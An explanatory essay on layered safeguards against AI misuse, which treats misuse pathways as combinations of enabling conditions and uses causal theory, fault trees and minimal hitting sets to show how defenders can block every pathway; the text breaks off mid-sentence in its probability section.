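# Layered safeguards against AI misuse: how to block every pathway to harm

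## Misuse pathways as sets of enabling conditions

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an artificial intelligence system to cause harm. For example, a fraudster might have a chatbot write convincing letters to his victims, or an intruder might have a coding model search other people's software for weaknesses. Honest users want much the same abilities to write ordinary letters and repair software. Researchers call a model's capability dangerous if it would substantially help a malicious user cause serious harm. Criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and underground marketplaces sell packaged AI tools that reduce the skill needed for an attack, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

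A safeguard is any measure that removes a condition the harm depends on, or makes that condition less likely to hold. Some safeguards are part of the AI system, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering what users send and receive, and monitoring accounts. Others don't involve AI, such as a supplier's checks on who is buying a hazardous material. Because any safeguard can fail, developers combine safeguards at training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards. The Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence in depth, meaning that when one safeguard fails, others should still prevent the harm.

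How much a developer can do about misuse depends on how people access the model. Users reach a hosted model only through its provider's service, so the provider can filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers produced by training. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and alter it, including its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* summarises Bengio and colleagues' finding that misuse is harder to prevent and trace for open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models in November 2025. If that lag holds, a capability that only hosted models have today will be available for download within about a year.

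Adding safeguards does not help much if they all block the same route to harm, because other routes stay as open as before. To judge whether a set of safeguards is adequate, one first has to list the combinations of conditions that would make the harm possible.

### Conditions and pathways

An enabling condition is something that must hold for a given route to harm to succeed: help from a model, say, or possession of a material that suppliers sell only to approved buyers. A pathway is a set of enabling conditions that together suffice for the harm, with none to spare. Most serious harms have more than one. The harm occurs if at least one pathway is complete, and a pathway is complete only if all its conditions hold:

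harm = OR over pathways of (AND over the conditions in the pathway)

An attacker needs only one pathway to succeed but must secure every condition on it. A defender therefore has to block every pathway, but can block each one by removing a single condition.

"With none to spare" means that a pathway includes no unnecessary conditions. If conditions a and b together suffice for harm, then a, b and c also suffice, but c contributes nothing, and a defender who removed c to block the pathway would waste the effort. We can test a proposed pathway by removing its conditions one at a time and checking whether the rest still suffice. If they do, the removed condition does not belong. Logicians call a set that passes this test minimal. A minimal set can still be long. A pathway of nine conditions is minimal if it needs all nine, even if another pathway leads to the same harm with only two.

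A necessary condition is an enabling condition that appears in every pathway, so the harm cannot come about by any of the listed routes without it. A sufficient condition would be a pathway with one member. Most of the conditions that people argue about in AI policy are probably neither necessary nor sufficient. Philosophers and epidemiologists explained some time ago why such conditions can still matter, even when people object that "he could have found it elsewhere" or "it would have been useless without the material".

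### Causes that are neither necessary nor sufficient

In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) imagined a house fire that experts trace to an electrical short-circuit. They cannot mean that the short-circuit was necessary, since a short-circuit somewhere else or an overturned oil stove could also have set the house on fire. They also cannot mean that it was sufficient, since the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or with a good sprinkler at the right spot.

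Mackie answered that the short-circuit was an indispensable part of a combination that was enough to cause the fire. The other parts were the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler, which would not have caused a fire without the short-circuit. Other combinations could also have burned the house, but none of them was present. He called such a cause an INUS condition: an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient* for the result.

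Mackie also expressed the idea as a formula. A stands for the short-circuit, B for the flammable material and not-C for the absence of a sprinkler. The fire occurs if and only if "(A and B and not-C) or (D and E and F) or (G and H and I) or ..." holds, where each bracket is a minimal sufficient combination. To focus on A, he shortened this to "(AX or Y)", where X is the rest of A's combination and Y is all the other combinations. A is an INUS condition when this shorter formula is necessary and sufficient for the result but neither A nor X is sufficient alone. Mackie's formula is an OR of ANDs, like the one for enabling conditions.

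Two of his qualifications matter for misuse. First, an indispensable part may still be replaceable. If AX suffices, perhaps KX does too, with K in A's place. A is not redundant in AX, because X alone achieves nothing, but someone who lost A could turn to K. Second, the formula gives a necessary condition for the fire only if it includes every combination that would have sufficed. Experts can trace the actual course of a house fire and rule out the alternatives, but a defender who looks ahead has no trace to follow. Pathways that nobody listed are therefore a separate problem, discussed in a later section on checking.

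Epidemiology got its version in 1976, when Kenneth Rothman proposed that diseases arise from "sufficient causes", each a set of "component causes" that produce the disease when they act together. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) traces the model's origins to Mackie, while *Educational note* (Pearce and Vandenbroucke, 2019) says only that the two approaches align. *Unraveling Causality* (Suzuki, 2025) notes that similar models exist in law and psychology, so several fields may well have arrived at the idea because they faced the same difficulty.

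Rothman drew each sufficient cause as a pie and each component cause as a slice. The disease occurs when any one pie is complete. A slice may appear in one pie or several, and a slice that appears in every pie is a necessary cause. Shimonovich and colleagues use the example of the bacterium behind tuberculosis, which is a slice of every tuberculosis pie but never a whole pie, since many people carry it without falling ill.

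The conditions that enable a harm can arise at different times. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe a person whose head injury permanently disturbs their balance. Years later, that person falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. The old injury, the ice, the shoes, the wind and the lack of a handrail together cause the fracture. Misuse can likewise depend on skills that someone learned long before any harmful plan existed.

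Removing a component that is neither necessary nor sufficient stops only the cases in which every completed pie contained that component, though there may be many of these. Rothman and Greenland add that nobody has to know all the components of a pie to break it, because removing any one of them is enough. A defender can therefore block a misuse pathway without knowing all its conditions, as long as one is known and removable. This reassurance does not extend to pathways the defender doesn't know exist.

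The pies also show why it is a mistake, though a common one, to expect shares of blame to add up to 100%. Rothman and Greenland give invented rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 person-years: 1 among people who neither smoke nor drink, 4 among those who only smoke, 3 among those who only drink, and 12 among those who do both. If the differences reflect real effects, people who do both would have had a rate of 3 instead of 12 had they not smoked, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases, or 75%. Had they smoked but not drunk, their rate would have been 4, so drinking accounts for 8 of every 12, or 67%. The shares add up to 142% because some cases needed both habits and are correctly counted in both shares. *The causal pie model* gives the more extreme example of a household lamp that needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a grid and a power source. Each of the five is fully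 responsible for the light, so their shares add up to 500%.

The same error is easy to make in arguments about AI risk. Even if lax control of materials accounts for 90% of the danger from some form of misuse, AI could still account for more than 10%. If every case comes from one pathway that requires both a model's help and a restricted material, removing either one would prevent every case.

The condition that looks most like "the cause" is not necessarily the one worth removing. Phenylketonuria, a disorder that leads to intellectual disability, requires both certain genes and a diet high in the amino acid phenylalanine. Almost everyone eats such a diet and few people have the genes, so the disease seems purely genetic. Pearce and Vandenbroucke explain that doctors nevertheless prevent the disability through diet, because changing the genes is not yet practical. Similarly, a new AI model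 tends to attract attention among the conditions of a misuse pathway because it is new, but another condition may be easier to remove.

In Rothman's definition, a sufficient cause *inevitably* produces its effect. No short list of conditions can guarantee the outcome of a human undertaking, because people lose heart, make mistakes and run out of money. Epidemiologists have the same problem with disease, and Suzuki explains that they usually add a slice to each pie to represent everything unspecified. Misuse pathways need that slice too. Saying that three conditions "suffice" means that they suffice given persistence, competence and luck, which the list leaves out.

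### The same logic as a fault tree

Engineers draw these combinations as a fault tree. The failure they want to prevent, called the top event, goes at the top. Logical gates below it break it down into smaller failures. An OR gate passes a failure upwards if any of its inputs fails, and an AND gate does so only if all of them fail. The basic events at the bottom are those the analyst does not break down further. Engineers use fault trees in aerospace and nuclear power, and security specialists use a similar diagram called an attack tree.

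Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, illustrate the method with a real and rather charming installation in the Dutch city of Utrecht. An underwater camera shows fish waiting at a canal lock. Members of the public who watch the stream can ring a virtual doorbell, or the lock operator can spot the fish on the camera feed. In the fault tree, the lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to act:

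lock fails = electricity fails OR (public fails AND operator fails)

A cut set is any set of basic events that makes the top event happen. The doorbell tree has five: the electricity failure alone, the two human failures together, the electricity failure with either human failure, and all three events at once. Only the first two are minimal, meaning that if any event is removed, the remaining events no longer cause the top event. A pathway is a minimal cut set. Every fault tree of this kind reduces to an OR over its minimal cut sets, with an AND inside each, however many layers of gates it has.

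| Misuse | Mackie | Epidemiology | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Result | Disease | Top event |
| Enabling condition | INUS condition, in the standard case | Component cause | Basic event |
| Pathway | Minimal sufficient condition | Sufficient cause | Minimal cut set |
| Necessary condition | Part of every minimal sufficient condition | Necessary cause | Event in every minimal cut set |

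Standard fault trees contain no "not", so a further failure can never repair a system that has already failed, a property engineers call coherence. An analyst of misuse can preserve coherence by phrasing every condition in the direction that favours the harm, writing "the activity goes unnoticed" where Mackie might have written "not noticed". Conditions phrased this way can still depend on one another. For example, an attacker who relies on a hosted model leaves records with its provider, which could make it harder for the activity to go unnoticed. The tree shows what follows if the conditions hold, but not how likely they are to hold together.

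### Possible routes and the causes of one failure

A fault tree covers everything that could go wrong, but after an accident people want to know which of the events that happened caused it. The natural test is whether the failure would have happened without a given event, but this test doesn't work when causes are redundant. Suppose the electricity at the lock failed, and the public and the operator both missed the fish. Without the power cut, the lock would still have stayed shut because nobody raised the alert. If either the public or the operator had been attentive, the power cut would still have kept it shut. No single event passes the test, even though something clearly kept the lock shut. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* lists it among the problems that Mackie acknowledged for his own later account.

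The theory of actual causality, which Halpern and Pearl developed for computer science, repairs the test by letting the investigator change the surrounding conditions first. The investigator switches off the rival route, then asks whether the event makes a difference. According to *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), Pearl's defence of the theory starts from the intuition that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set, which is very close to Mackie's analysis of the short-circuit.

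The theory has three versions, which differ in how freely the investigator may alter other events when testing a suspected cause. The *original* definition lets the investigator give those events values they did not actually have. The *updated* definition also requires that the suspected cause still produce the failure when the investigator makes only some of those changes. The *modified* definition lets the investigator hold other events only at their actual values, and it allows a cause to consist of several events together.

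Caltais and colleagues prove results relating these definitions to minimal cut sets. In the simplest, if exactly one minimal cut set occurred and nothing else did, every event in that set is an actual cause of the failure under all three definitions. Each event in a possible route is therefore an actual cause in at least one possible accident, the one where only that route was complete.

Usually more events have occurred than the minimum needed for failure. They prove that if every event in a minimal cut set has occurred, each of those events is an actual cause under the original and updated definitions, whatever else occurred. The converse, that every actual cause belongs to a minimal cut set that occurred, does not hold for every tree, but it does hold for two common shapes. In one, no event feeds into more than one gate. In the other, called disjunctive normal form, the tree has a single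 OR at the top, a row of ANDs beneath it and the basic events at the bottom, and no AND's events are all contained in another's.

The modified definition behaves differently. Under it, a cause is a smallest set of events without which the remaining events would not have produced the failure. In the overdetermined accident at the lock there are two such causes, and each is a pair: the power cut with the public's lapse, and the power cut with the operator's lapse. These are the smallest changes that would have let the fish through. (A corollary in the paper offers a test for minimal cut sets based on this definition: the set must produce the failure, and all its causes must be single events. As printed, the test is too generous. A power cut plus an inattentive public passes it, although the power cut alone would have been enough.)

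Two fault trees with identical cut sets can imply different causes for the same incident. The doorbell's logic can also be written as "(electricity fails OR public fails) AND (electricity fails OR operator fails)". Suppose the electricity failed and the public missed the fish, while the operator stayed alert. In the tree as first drawn, the public's lapse is not a cause, because the alert as a whole did not fail. In the rewritten tree, it is a cause under the original definition. Caltais and colleagues regard this as a strength. A gate in the middle of the tree represents a real event that might happen for reasons the analyst has missed, so a different drawing is a different claim about the world. Anyone who uses a tree to assign responsibility after an incident should therefore be able to defend its intermediate steps, though any logically equivalent tree will do for listing the routes.

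### An example with six conditions

An invented example makes the rest concrete. It concerns some serious harm, which can stay unnamed, and six enabling conditions:

- H: a hosted model helps.
- O: an open-weight model helps.
- M: the person obtains a restricted material.
- U: the activity goes unnoticed.
- E: the person has the expertise already.
- L: the person has legitimate access to a laboratory.

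The example leaves out the person's intent, which we take for granted. If intent were on the list, it would be a necessary condition, because it would appear in every pathway, as the tuberculosis bacterium appears in every pie. Leaving it out means choosing what Mackie called a causal field. "What causes influenza?" can mean what separates people who catch it from people who don't, either in the whole population or only among those already exposed to the virus. Here the field is people who want to cause the harm, and the question is what would let them succeed.

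There are three pathways: {H, M, U}, {O, M, U} and {E, L}. Someone without expertise can get help from either kind of model, but then has to obtain the material and escape notice. Someone with expertise and a legitimate place in a laboratory needs neither model. That pathway lacks U because the work looks authorised: colleagues may watch it every day and see nothing to report. It lacks M because the example treats legitimate access as bringing with it whatever the work requires. In full:

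harm = (H AND M AND U) OR (O AND M AND U) OR (E AND L)

Each set is minimal. Removing H from {H, M, U} leaves the person with a material but no knowledge of how to use it, and someone with expertise but no laboratory cannot cause the harm either. The set {H, M, U, E} would also lead to the harm, but it is not a pathway because E is unnecessary.

H and O are replaceable parts in Mackie's sense. Each is needed in its own pathway, because M and U alone do not cause the harm, but either can stand in for the other. One could also write the first two pathways as "M AND U AND (H OR O)", with "some model helps" as an intermediate event. The pathway {E, L} contains no AI, so completing it is not AI misuse, but the harm is the same and a defender who cares about the harm has to count it.

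The example is in disjunctive normal form, and in the rewritten version with "some model helps", no event feeds into more than one gate. The stronger result of Caltais and colleagues therefore covers both drawings, so both give the same causes under the original and updated definitions. For example, if an attacker had help from a hosted model (H), obtained the material (M) and went unnoticed (U), and was also an expert (E) but had no laboratory, then H, M and U caused the harm and E did not.

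Suppose that another attacker, without expertise, used both a hosted model and an open-weight model. Either would have been enough, so two pathways were complete. Under the original and updated definitions, H, O, M and U were all causes. Under the modified definition, the causes were M alone, U alone, and H together with O. The modified definition is more useful for identifying what would have prevented this incident, because there would have been no harm without the material, whereas losing the hosted model alone would have changed nothing. Mackie gave a similar example from cricket. A wicket-keeper who is also a good batsman gets injured. His side loses his runs, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either misfortune would have lost the match by itself, so neither was necessary to the defeat. The injury was necessary, as M and U were, because it led to both misfortunes and the side would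 have won without it.

Investigations of past incidents are therefore inherently limited. Investigators of an attack that used {H, M, U} can correctly identify all three causes and recommend a remedy for H, but nothing in the incident would have led them to consider O, which would have served the attacker equally well, or {E, L}.

The table removes one condition at a time. Six conditions that each hold or fail give 64 combinations, of which 25 complete at least one pathway. The last column shows how many of those 25 would still end in harm after the condition is removed.

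| Condition removed | Pathways still open | Harmful combinations left, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| H | {O, M, U} and {E, L} | 22 |
| O | {H, M, U} and {E, L} | 22 |
| M | {E, L} | 16 |
| U | {E, L} | 16 |
| E | {H, M, U} and {O, M, U} | 12 |
| L | {H, M, U} and {O, M, U} | 12 |

The counts do not estimate risk, because they weight every combination equally and real combinations are not equally common. Removing E or L has a large effect in the table mainly because their pathway is short, so many of the 64 combinations complete it. In a population where hardly anyone has laboratory access, removing L would prevent very little. The explanation for the small gain from removing H is more robust because it depends on the structure of the pathways. H makes a difference only where O is absent and {E, L} is incomplete. In Suzuki's epidemiological scheme, a person who will suffer the outcome with or without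 the exposure is "doomed". Likewise, losing hosted help makes no difference to an attacker who already has O, M and U.

Every row of the table has at least one open pathway, because {H, M, U} and {E, L} have no member in common and so none of the six conditions belongs to all three pathways. A defender therefore has to remove at least two conditions, and the conditions removed must form a blocking set, a set whose removal breaks every pathway. H and O do not form a blocking set, because {E, L} needs no model and stays open without them.

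## Finding the safeguards that block every pathway

Removing a set of conditions blocks the harm if and only if the set includes at least one condition from every pathway. Removing one condition is enough to disable a pathway, but any pathway left intact is still sufficient for the harm.

Mathematicians call such a set a hitting set. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter (1987) defined a hitting set for a collection of sets as a set that shares at least one member with each of them. He called it minimal if no smaller part of it is also a hitting set. In the example, {M, E, L} hits all three pathways, but it is not minimal because {M, L} also hits them.

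Some harms are easier to block because they require several conditions at once. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree in which six conditions must all hold before the catastrophe can happen, so removing any one of them would prevent it.

### Multiplying out the pathways

A defender can find every minimal blocking set in four steps:

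1. List the pathways, and drop any that contains another.
2. Turn the OR of ANDs into an AND of ORs. The harm needs one pathway with all its conditions in place, so preventing it takes a missing condition in the first pathway, and one in the second, and so on.
3. Multiply out, by choosing one condition from each pathway in every possible way.
4. Drop any resulting set that contains another.

In the example, let a small letter mean that the defender removes the condition, so that h means "H is gone". Step 2 then gives:

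no harm = (h OR m OR u) AND (o OR m OR u) AND (e OR l)

It is easiest to multiply the brackets two at a time. The first two give nine combinations. Choosing m from both gives M alone, and choosing u from both gives U alone. Of the other seven, six contain M or U and drop out, which leaves {H, O}. So there are three ways to block both pathways that involve a model: {M}, {U} and {H, O}. The last bracket adds E or L to each, which makes six minimal blocking sets:

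{M, E}, {M, L}, {U, E}, {U, L}, {H, O, E}, {H, O, L}

H never appears without O, because either kind of model can stand in for the other.

Berge's procedure takes the pathways one at a time and discards the larger sets along the way. In *The minimal hitting set generation problem*, a survey of twenty such algorithms, Gainer-Dewar and Vera-Licona (2016) call it the first systematic one. The order of the pathways doesn't affect the answer, but a bad order can make the intermediate lists much longer.

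### Pathways and blocking sets are duals

If we feed the six blocking sets back into the same procedure, we get {H, M, U}, {O, M, U} and {E, L}, the pathways we started with.

The reason is that an attacker who lacks every condition in some blocking set cannot succeed, so he needs at least one condition from each of the six sets. E and L together are enough, since every set contains one or the other. An attacker without L needs M because of {M, L}, U because of {U, L}, and either H or O because of {H, O, L}. An attacker without E needs the same conditions. The three pathways are therefore {E, L}, {M, U, H} and {M, U, O}. Gainer-Dewar and Vera-Licona give the general result that the dual of the dual is the original list, provided that no set on the original list contains another.

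This is a useful check on the arithmetic. If the second pass returns anything other than the original pathways, the arithmetic contains an error. The check can't detect a pathway that nobody listed, because it is missing from both passes.

The same duality appears in engineers' fault trees, where a "cut set" causes the failure, called the top event, and a "path set" prevents it. With misuse, the top event is the harm, so a misuse pathway is a minimal cut set and a minimal blocking set is a minimal path set. The names are confusing here because they better suit a system that is supposed to keep working. In a power grid, for example, a path of working components carries the current, and a set of failures that breaks every path cuts it off.

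The fish doorbell of Caltais and colleagues has two minimal path sets as well as two minimal cut sets. One path set is the power supply and an attentive public, and the other is the power supply and an attentive operator. Either set guarantees that the lock opens.

Even specialists can misstate the definition of a minimal path set. *BFL* (2022), which presents a logic for reasoning about fault trees, explains minimal path sets in words as the smallest sets of events that keep the system running as long as none of them fails. But its formal definition describes a set of failures that is not enough to bring the system down. Taken literally, that makes the empty set the only minimal path set, because a system in which nothing has failed is running. The paper's worked example uses the verbal definition, under which two minimal cut sets of two events each, with no overlap, give four minimal path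 sets.

Biologists reverse the vocabulary again. Gainer-Dewar and Vera-Licona describe work by Klamt and Gilles in which a "cut set" is a set of reactions whose removal stops an unwanted chemical reaction in a cell. When the term appears in a new paper, it helps to check first whether the cut causes the bad outcome or prevents it.

### Conditions beyond the defender's reach

All six blocking sets are available only if the defender can remove anything, which is seldom true. Nobody can make an expert forget what she knows, so E has to stay. That rules out three of the six sets and leaves {M, L}, {U, L} and {H, O, L}. All three contain L, because it is the only part of {E, L} that the defender can still remove.

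O is different because a defender may be able to remove it temporarily. A developer can withhold a capable model's weights, but once they are public, defenders can't remove the copies. {H, O, L} is then ruled out, like the sets containing E, and only {M, L} and {U, L} remain.

H has now disappeared from the list altogether, although removing it is as easy as ever. To see why, cross out the conditions that the defender can't remove. The pathways {H, M, U}, {O, M, U} and {E, L} shrink to {H, M, U}, {M, U} and {L}. Now {H, M, U} contains {M, U}, so anything that blocks the open-weight pathway also blocks the hosted one, and the hosted one drops out of the calculation. (This assumes safeguards that work perfectly or not at all. A later section deals with safeguards that work only some of the time.)

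*Trust a Few* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) applies the same reasoning to security protocols, the message exchanges that computers use to establish each other's identity. A protocol relies on assumptions, such as that a certain key has stayed secret, and each possible attack has a "stopping set", the assumptions that would each rule it out. In the paper's opening example, A proves its identity to B by signing a random number that B has just sent. An attacker who holds A's key can forge the signature, and only the secrecy of A's key stops that. An attacker can also replay an old signature if B ever reuses a number, and only fresh numbers stop that. A more elaborate forgery uses both parties' keys, so the secrecy of either key stops it. Since the secrecy of A's key is already needed to stop the simple forgery, the protocol needs only that and fresh numbers. The secrecy of B's key, like H, is unnecessary.

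They also prove that there is only one minimal blocking set if and only if every attack left after this trimming has only one assumption that stops it. In the misuse example, if U were also beyond reach, the trimmed pathways would be {M} and {L}, and {M, L} would be the only minimal blocking set. If an attack has an empty stopping set, no blocking set exists.

Which items can be removed also depends on who is defending. The provider of a hosted model controls H and perhaps nothing else on the list. If we keep only the items it controls, the pathways become {H} and two empty sets, and no choice of removals can hit an empty set. The provider can close its own pathway, but it can't prevent this harm alone, however good its filters are. A developer that could withhold both kinds of model would still face {E, L}, so someone else, probably outside the AI companies, has to deal with the laboratory.

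### The cheapest blocking set

Suppose the weights are not yet public, so the defender can still remove O but cannot remove E. Suppose also that removing H costs 1, L 2, M 3, U 4 and O 5. These numbers are invented, and each includes both money and the burden on honest users.

The three available sets then cost 5 for {M, L}, 6 for {U, L} and 8 for {H, O, L}, so the defender should choose {M, L}. The cost of L doesn't affect this choice, because all three sets include it. {M, L} stays cheapest as long as M costs less than U and less than H and O combined.

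A planner in a hurry might skip the list of blocking sets and buy whatever looks like the best value at each step. Computer scientists call this a greedy method. Here, value means the lowest cost per newly blocked pathway:

| Condition | Cost | Per pathway, at the start | After buying H | After buying H and L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 1 | bought | bought |
| O | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| M | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
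| U | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| L | 2 | 2 | 2 | bought |
| Best value | | H | L | M |

The planner buys H, then L, then M, and pays 6. H is redundant because M blocks both pathways that involve a model. The planner chose H first because it blocked one pathway for 1, whereas M blocked two for 1.5 each. But the planner still had to block {O, M, U}, and M was the cheapest way to do that.

One remedy is to go back through the purchases and drop any that the others make unnecessary. Here that gives {M, L}, though it only saves money if nobody has spent it yet. It also doesn't always find the cheapest set. If O cost 2.5 instead of 5, the planner would buy H, L and O for 5.5. None of the three is redundant, yet {M, L} still costs 5. Mittal and Thakkar note a related limit of dropping unneeded assumptions one by one, which leads to a minimal set but doesn't show whether there are others.

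Real designs can contain this kind of redundancy too. In 2005, researchers found a serious flaw in an extension of Kerberos, a widely used system for logging in to computer networks. In their model of the repair adopted in the standard, Mittal and Thakkar found that the user's machine could confirm the server's identity without one of the published assumptions.

### Why long lists are hard

The multiplication is easy to do by hand for three pathways, but the list of blocking sets can grow very fast as pathways are added. Gainer-Dewar and Vera-Licona give the example of pathways that each consist of two conditions and share none. A minimal blocking set removes exactly one condition from each pathway, so n such pathways have 2ⁿ minimal blocking sets, which is more than a million for twenty pathways.

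A defender who wants only one good set doesn't need the whole list, but the problem is still hard. Karp proved in 1972 that deciding whether a collection has a hitting set of at most k members is NP-complete. Checking a proposed set is quick, but no known method always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Finding the cheapest set is at least as hard, because when every safeguard costs the same, the cheapest set is also the smallest.

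This is a statement about the worst case, and people routinely solve large instances. The survey gives sudoku as an example. Many puzzles with 17 clues have a unique solution, but nobody had found one with 16. McGuire and colleagues turned the question into a search for hitting sets, ran it on a supercomputing cluster and proved that no 16-clue puzzle has a unique solution. A misuse analysis with 20 conditions has only about a million possible sets of removals, few enough for a computer to test every one. I expect getting the list of pathways right to be harder than the computation.

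### Reiter's tree

Reiter studied how to work out which parts of a machine are broken when it gives wrong answers. He called a set of parts a conflict set if, given what the machine did, they can't all be working properly. A diagnosis is a minimal set of faulty parts that would explain the machine's behavior, and he proved that the possible diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. One of his examples is an adding circuit with five logic gates and two wrong outputs. The outputs imply that at least one of the two exclusive-or gates is faulty. They also imply a fault in at least one of the first exclusive-or gate, the second AND gate and the OR gate. So either the first exclusive-or gate is broken, which would explain both wrong outputs, or the second one is broken along with the second AND gate or the OR gate.

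He found these sets by building a tree. In the misuse example, where E can't be removed, the tree can start from any pathway, such as {E, L}. L is the only removable condition in that pathway, so the tree begins with one branch, L. Removing L leaves {H, M, U} open, so the branch splits into {L, H}, {L, M} and {L, U}. Removing {L, M} or {L, U} leaves no pathway open, so both are blocking sets. Removing {L, H} leaves {O, M, U} open. Adding O gives the third blocking set, {L, H, O}. Adding M or U would only produce a larger version of a set already found, so the tree stops there.

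The tree grows one level at a time, so it produces small sets before large ones, and an analyst who can make only two removals can stop at the second level. The method also finds a pathway only when one is needed. This mattered to Reiter because each conflict set required a computationally demanding run of a theorem prover, a program that derives logical consequences. For the adding circuit, one run of his method needed only two of the twelve conflict sets.

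Reiter's shortcuts for trimming the tree contained a bug. In *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis*, Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson gave the example of the collection {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c}, {b, d} and {b}, whose minimal hitting sets are {a, b} and {b, c}. Reiter's method can lose {a, b} because one rule closes a branch when another branch already leads to the same set, and then a different rule cuts off that other branch. Their fix lets branches rejoin, so that a set reached in two ways survives the loss of one. The bug arises only when one set in the collection contains another, so a defender can avoid it by first dropping every pathway that contains a smaller one. The consequences would be tolerable anyway, since a planner who overlooks a blocking set may spend more than necessary, which is less serious than overlooking a pathway and possibly failing to prevent the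 harm.

### Starting without a full list

More recent methods save more work than Reiter's by starting with no list of explanations. *Model Based Diagnosis of Multiple Observations with Implicit Hitting Sets* (2017) uses a loop that computes a minimal hitting set for the explanations found so far and tests it. If the set fails, the loop extracts an explanation that the set missed and computes a new one.

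A defender using such a loop first proposes removing nothing, and the checker returns an open pathway, say {H, M, U}. With the invented prices, the cheapest way to block it is to remove H, at 1. The checker then returns {O, M, U}. The cheapest way to block both pathways is to remove M, at 3, so the defender drops H and proposes M. The checker returns {E, L}, the defender proposes {M, L}, and the checker finds no more open pathways. Unlike the greedy planner, which had to keep H once it had bought it, the defender reconsiders the whole plan each time a new pathway turns up, and so ends with the cheapest set.

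Mittal and Thakkar use such a loop to find all the minimal answers, with protocol-checking software as the checker. They ran it on 18 security goals across ten protocols, and its results always matched those from testing every possible set of assumptions. This shows that the loop works, but because both methods used the same checker, it doesn't show that the checker is correct. For misuse, the checker would often have to be a group of people looking for a way round the proposed safeguards, and they may miss a route that exists.

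### Attack graphs

In network security, by contrast, the analyst knows the possible steps but can't write out all their combinations. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, by Jha, Sheyner and Wing, represents the combinations as a graph instead. Each point on an attack graph is a state the network could be in, each arrow is one step an intruder could take, and a successful attack is a route from the starting state to the intruder's goal. A small graph can represent a very large number of combinations, since a graph whose size grows in proportion to n can contain routes for 2ⁿ different sets of steps.

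Security teams used to draw these graphs by hand, which becomes impractical beyond about a hundred points. Jha and colleagues generated theirs with a model checker, a program that explores every state a formal model can reach. They started with a network of two target machines and four kinds of intruder step. After they added two more machines, four more kinds of step and some other details, the graph had 5,948 points and 68,364 arrows.

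They call a set of steps critical if the intruder can't reach the goal without it, and show that this holds exactly when the set shares a step with every successful route, which is the blocking rule again. You can test a given set of safeguards by deleting the arrows they remove and checking whether any route to the goal is left. This is easy even on a large graph, because the time it takes grows only in proportion to the graph's size.

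Finding the smallest critical set is NP-complete, so the proposed method is a greedy one that repeatedly picks the step found in the most remaining combinations. It doesn't account for the steps' prices, but it does limit how many steps are chosen. If no step appears in more than d combinations, the resulting set is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/d times as large as the smallest possible. That is 1.5 times for d = 2 and about 5.2 times for d = 100. The result may be much closer to the minimum than this limit, but the planner can't tell without knowing the minimum.

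Sheyner and Wing, in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, later built the approach into a toolkit that uses standard approximation methods. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* expresses doubt that a model checker could handle a realistic set of intruder steps, even on a modest network. The graph contains every attack that the modelled steps allow, but it misses any attack that depends on a step the analyst left out.

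Jha and colleagues also allow for one measure removing several conditions, which the misuse example has so far ignored. Their paper first finds a small set of steps to remove, then a small set of measures that removes them. Doing the stages separately can miss the best answer. Suppose that a programme of laboratory inspections costs 4 and removes both U and L. The inspections alone would block every pathway, but a planner who had already chosen {M, L} as the cheapest set of conditions to remove would spend 5. To avoid this, the planner can replace each condition in a pathway with the measures that would remove it before multiplying out. {E, L} then becomes a list of every measure that would keep the expert out of the laboratory. The inspections are on all three lists, so the same four-step procedure finds them as a blocking set with one member.

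## How enabling conditions and safeguards interact

A defender who can't yet assemble a whole blocking set has to decide which safeguard to add next, and the best choice depends on which ones are already in place. Safeguards on the same pathway are usually substitutes, meaning that having one makes the other less valuable, because blocking a pathway twice prevents no more harm than blocking it once. Safeguards on parallel pathways are usually complements, meaning that having one makes the other more valuable, because closing one pathway helps less while the other stays open.

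### The example with probabilities

Suppose each of the six conditions has some probability of holding for a person who wants to cause the harm: 0.5 for H, 0.4 for O, 0.2 for M, 0.5 for U, and 0.1 each for E and L. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that the conditions are independent, so that knowing whether one holds says nothing about the others. (Real conditions wouldn't be. Experts are more likely than other people to work in laboratories, for example.)

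The chance that at least one kind of model helps is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The person also needs M and U, so the chance of completing a pathway that involves a model is 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.07. The chance of completing {E, L} is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The chance of completing neither is 0.93 × 0.99 = 0.9207, so the risk of harm is 1 − 0.9207 = 0.0793.

| Conditions removed | Risk left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
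| None | 0.0793 | |
| H | 0.0496 | 37% |
| O | 0.0595 | 25% |
| H and O | 0.0100 | 87% |
| M | 0.0100 | 87% |
| U | 0.0100 | 87% |
| M and U | 0.0100 | 87% |
| L | 0.0700 | 12% |
| M and L | 0 | 100% |

H and O are complements because removing both prevents more harm than the sum of the reductions from removing each alone. M and U are extreme substitutes because once the defender removes either one, removing the other prevents no further harm.

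This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If P(H) is the probability that H holds, and so on, then

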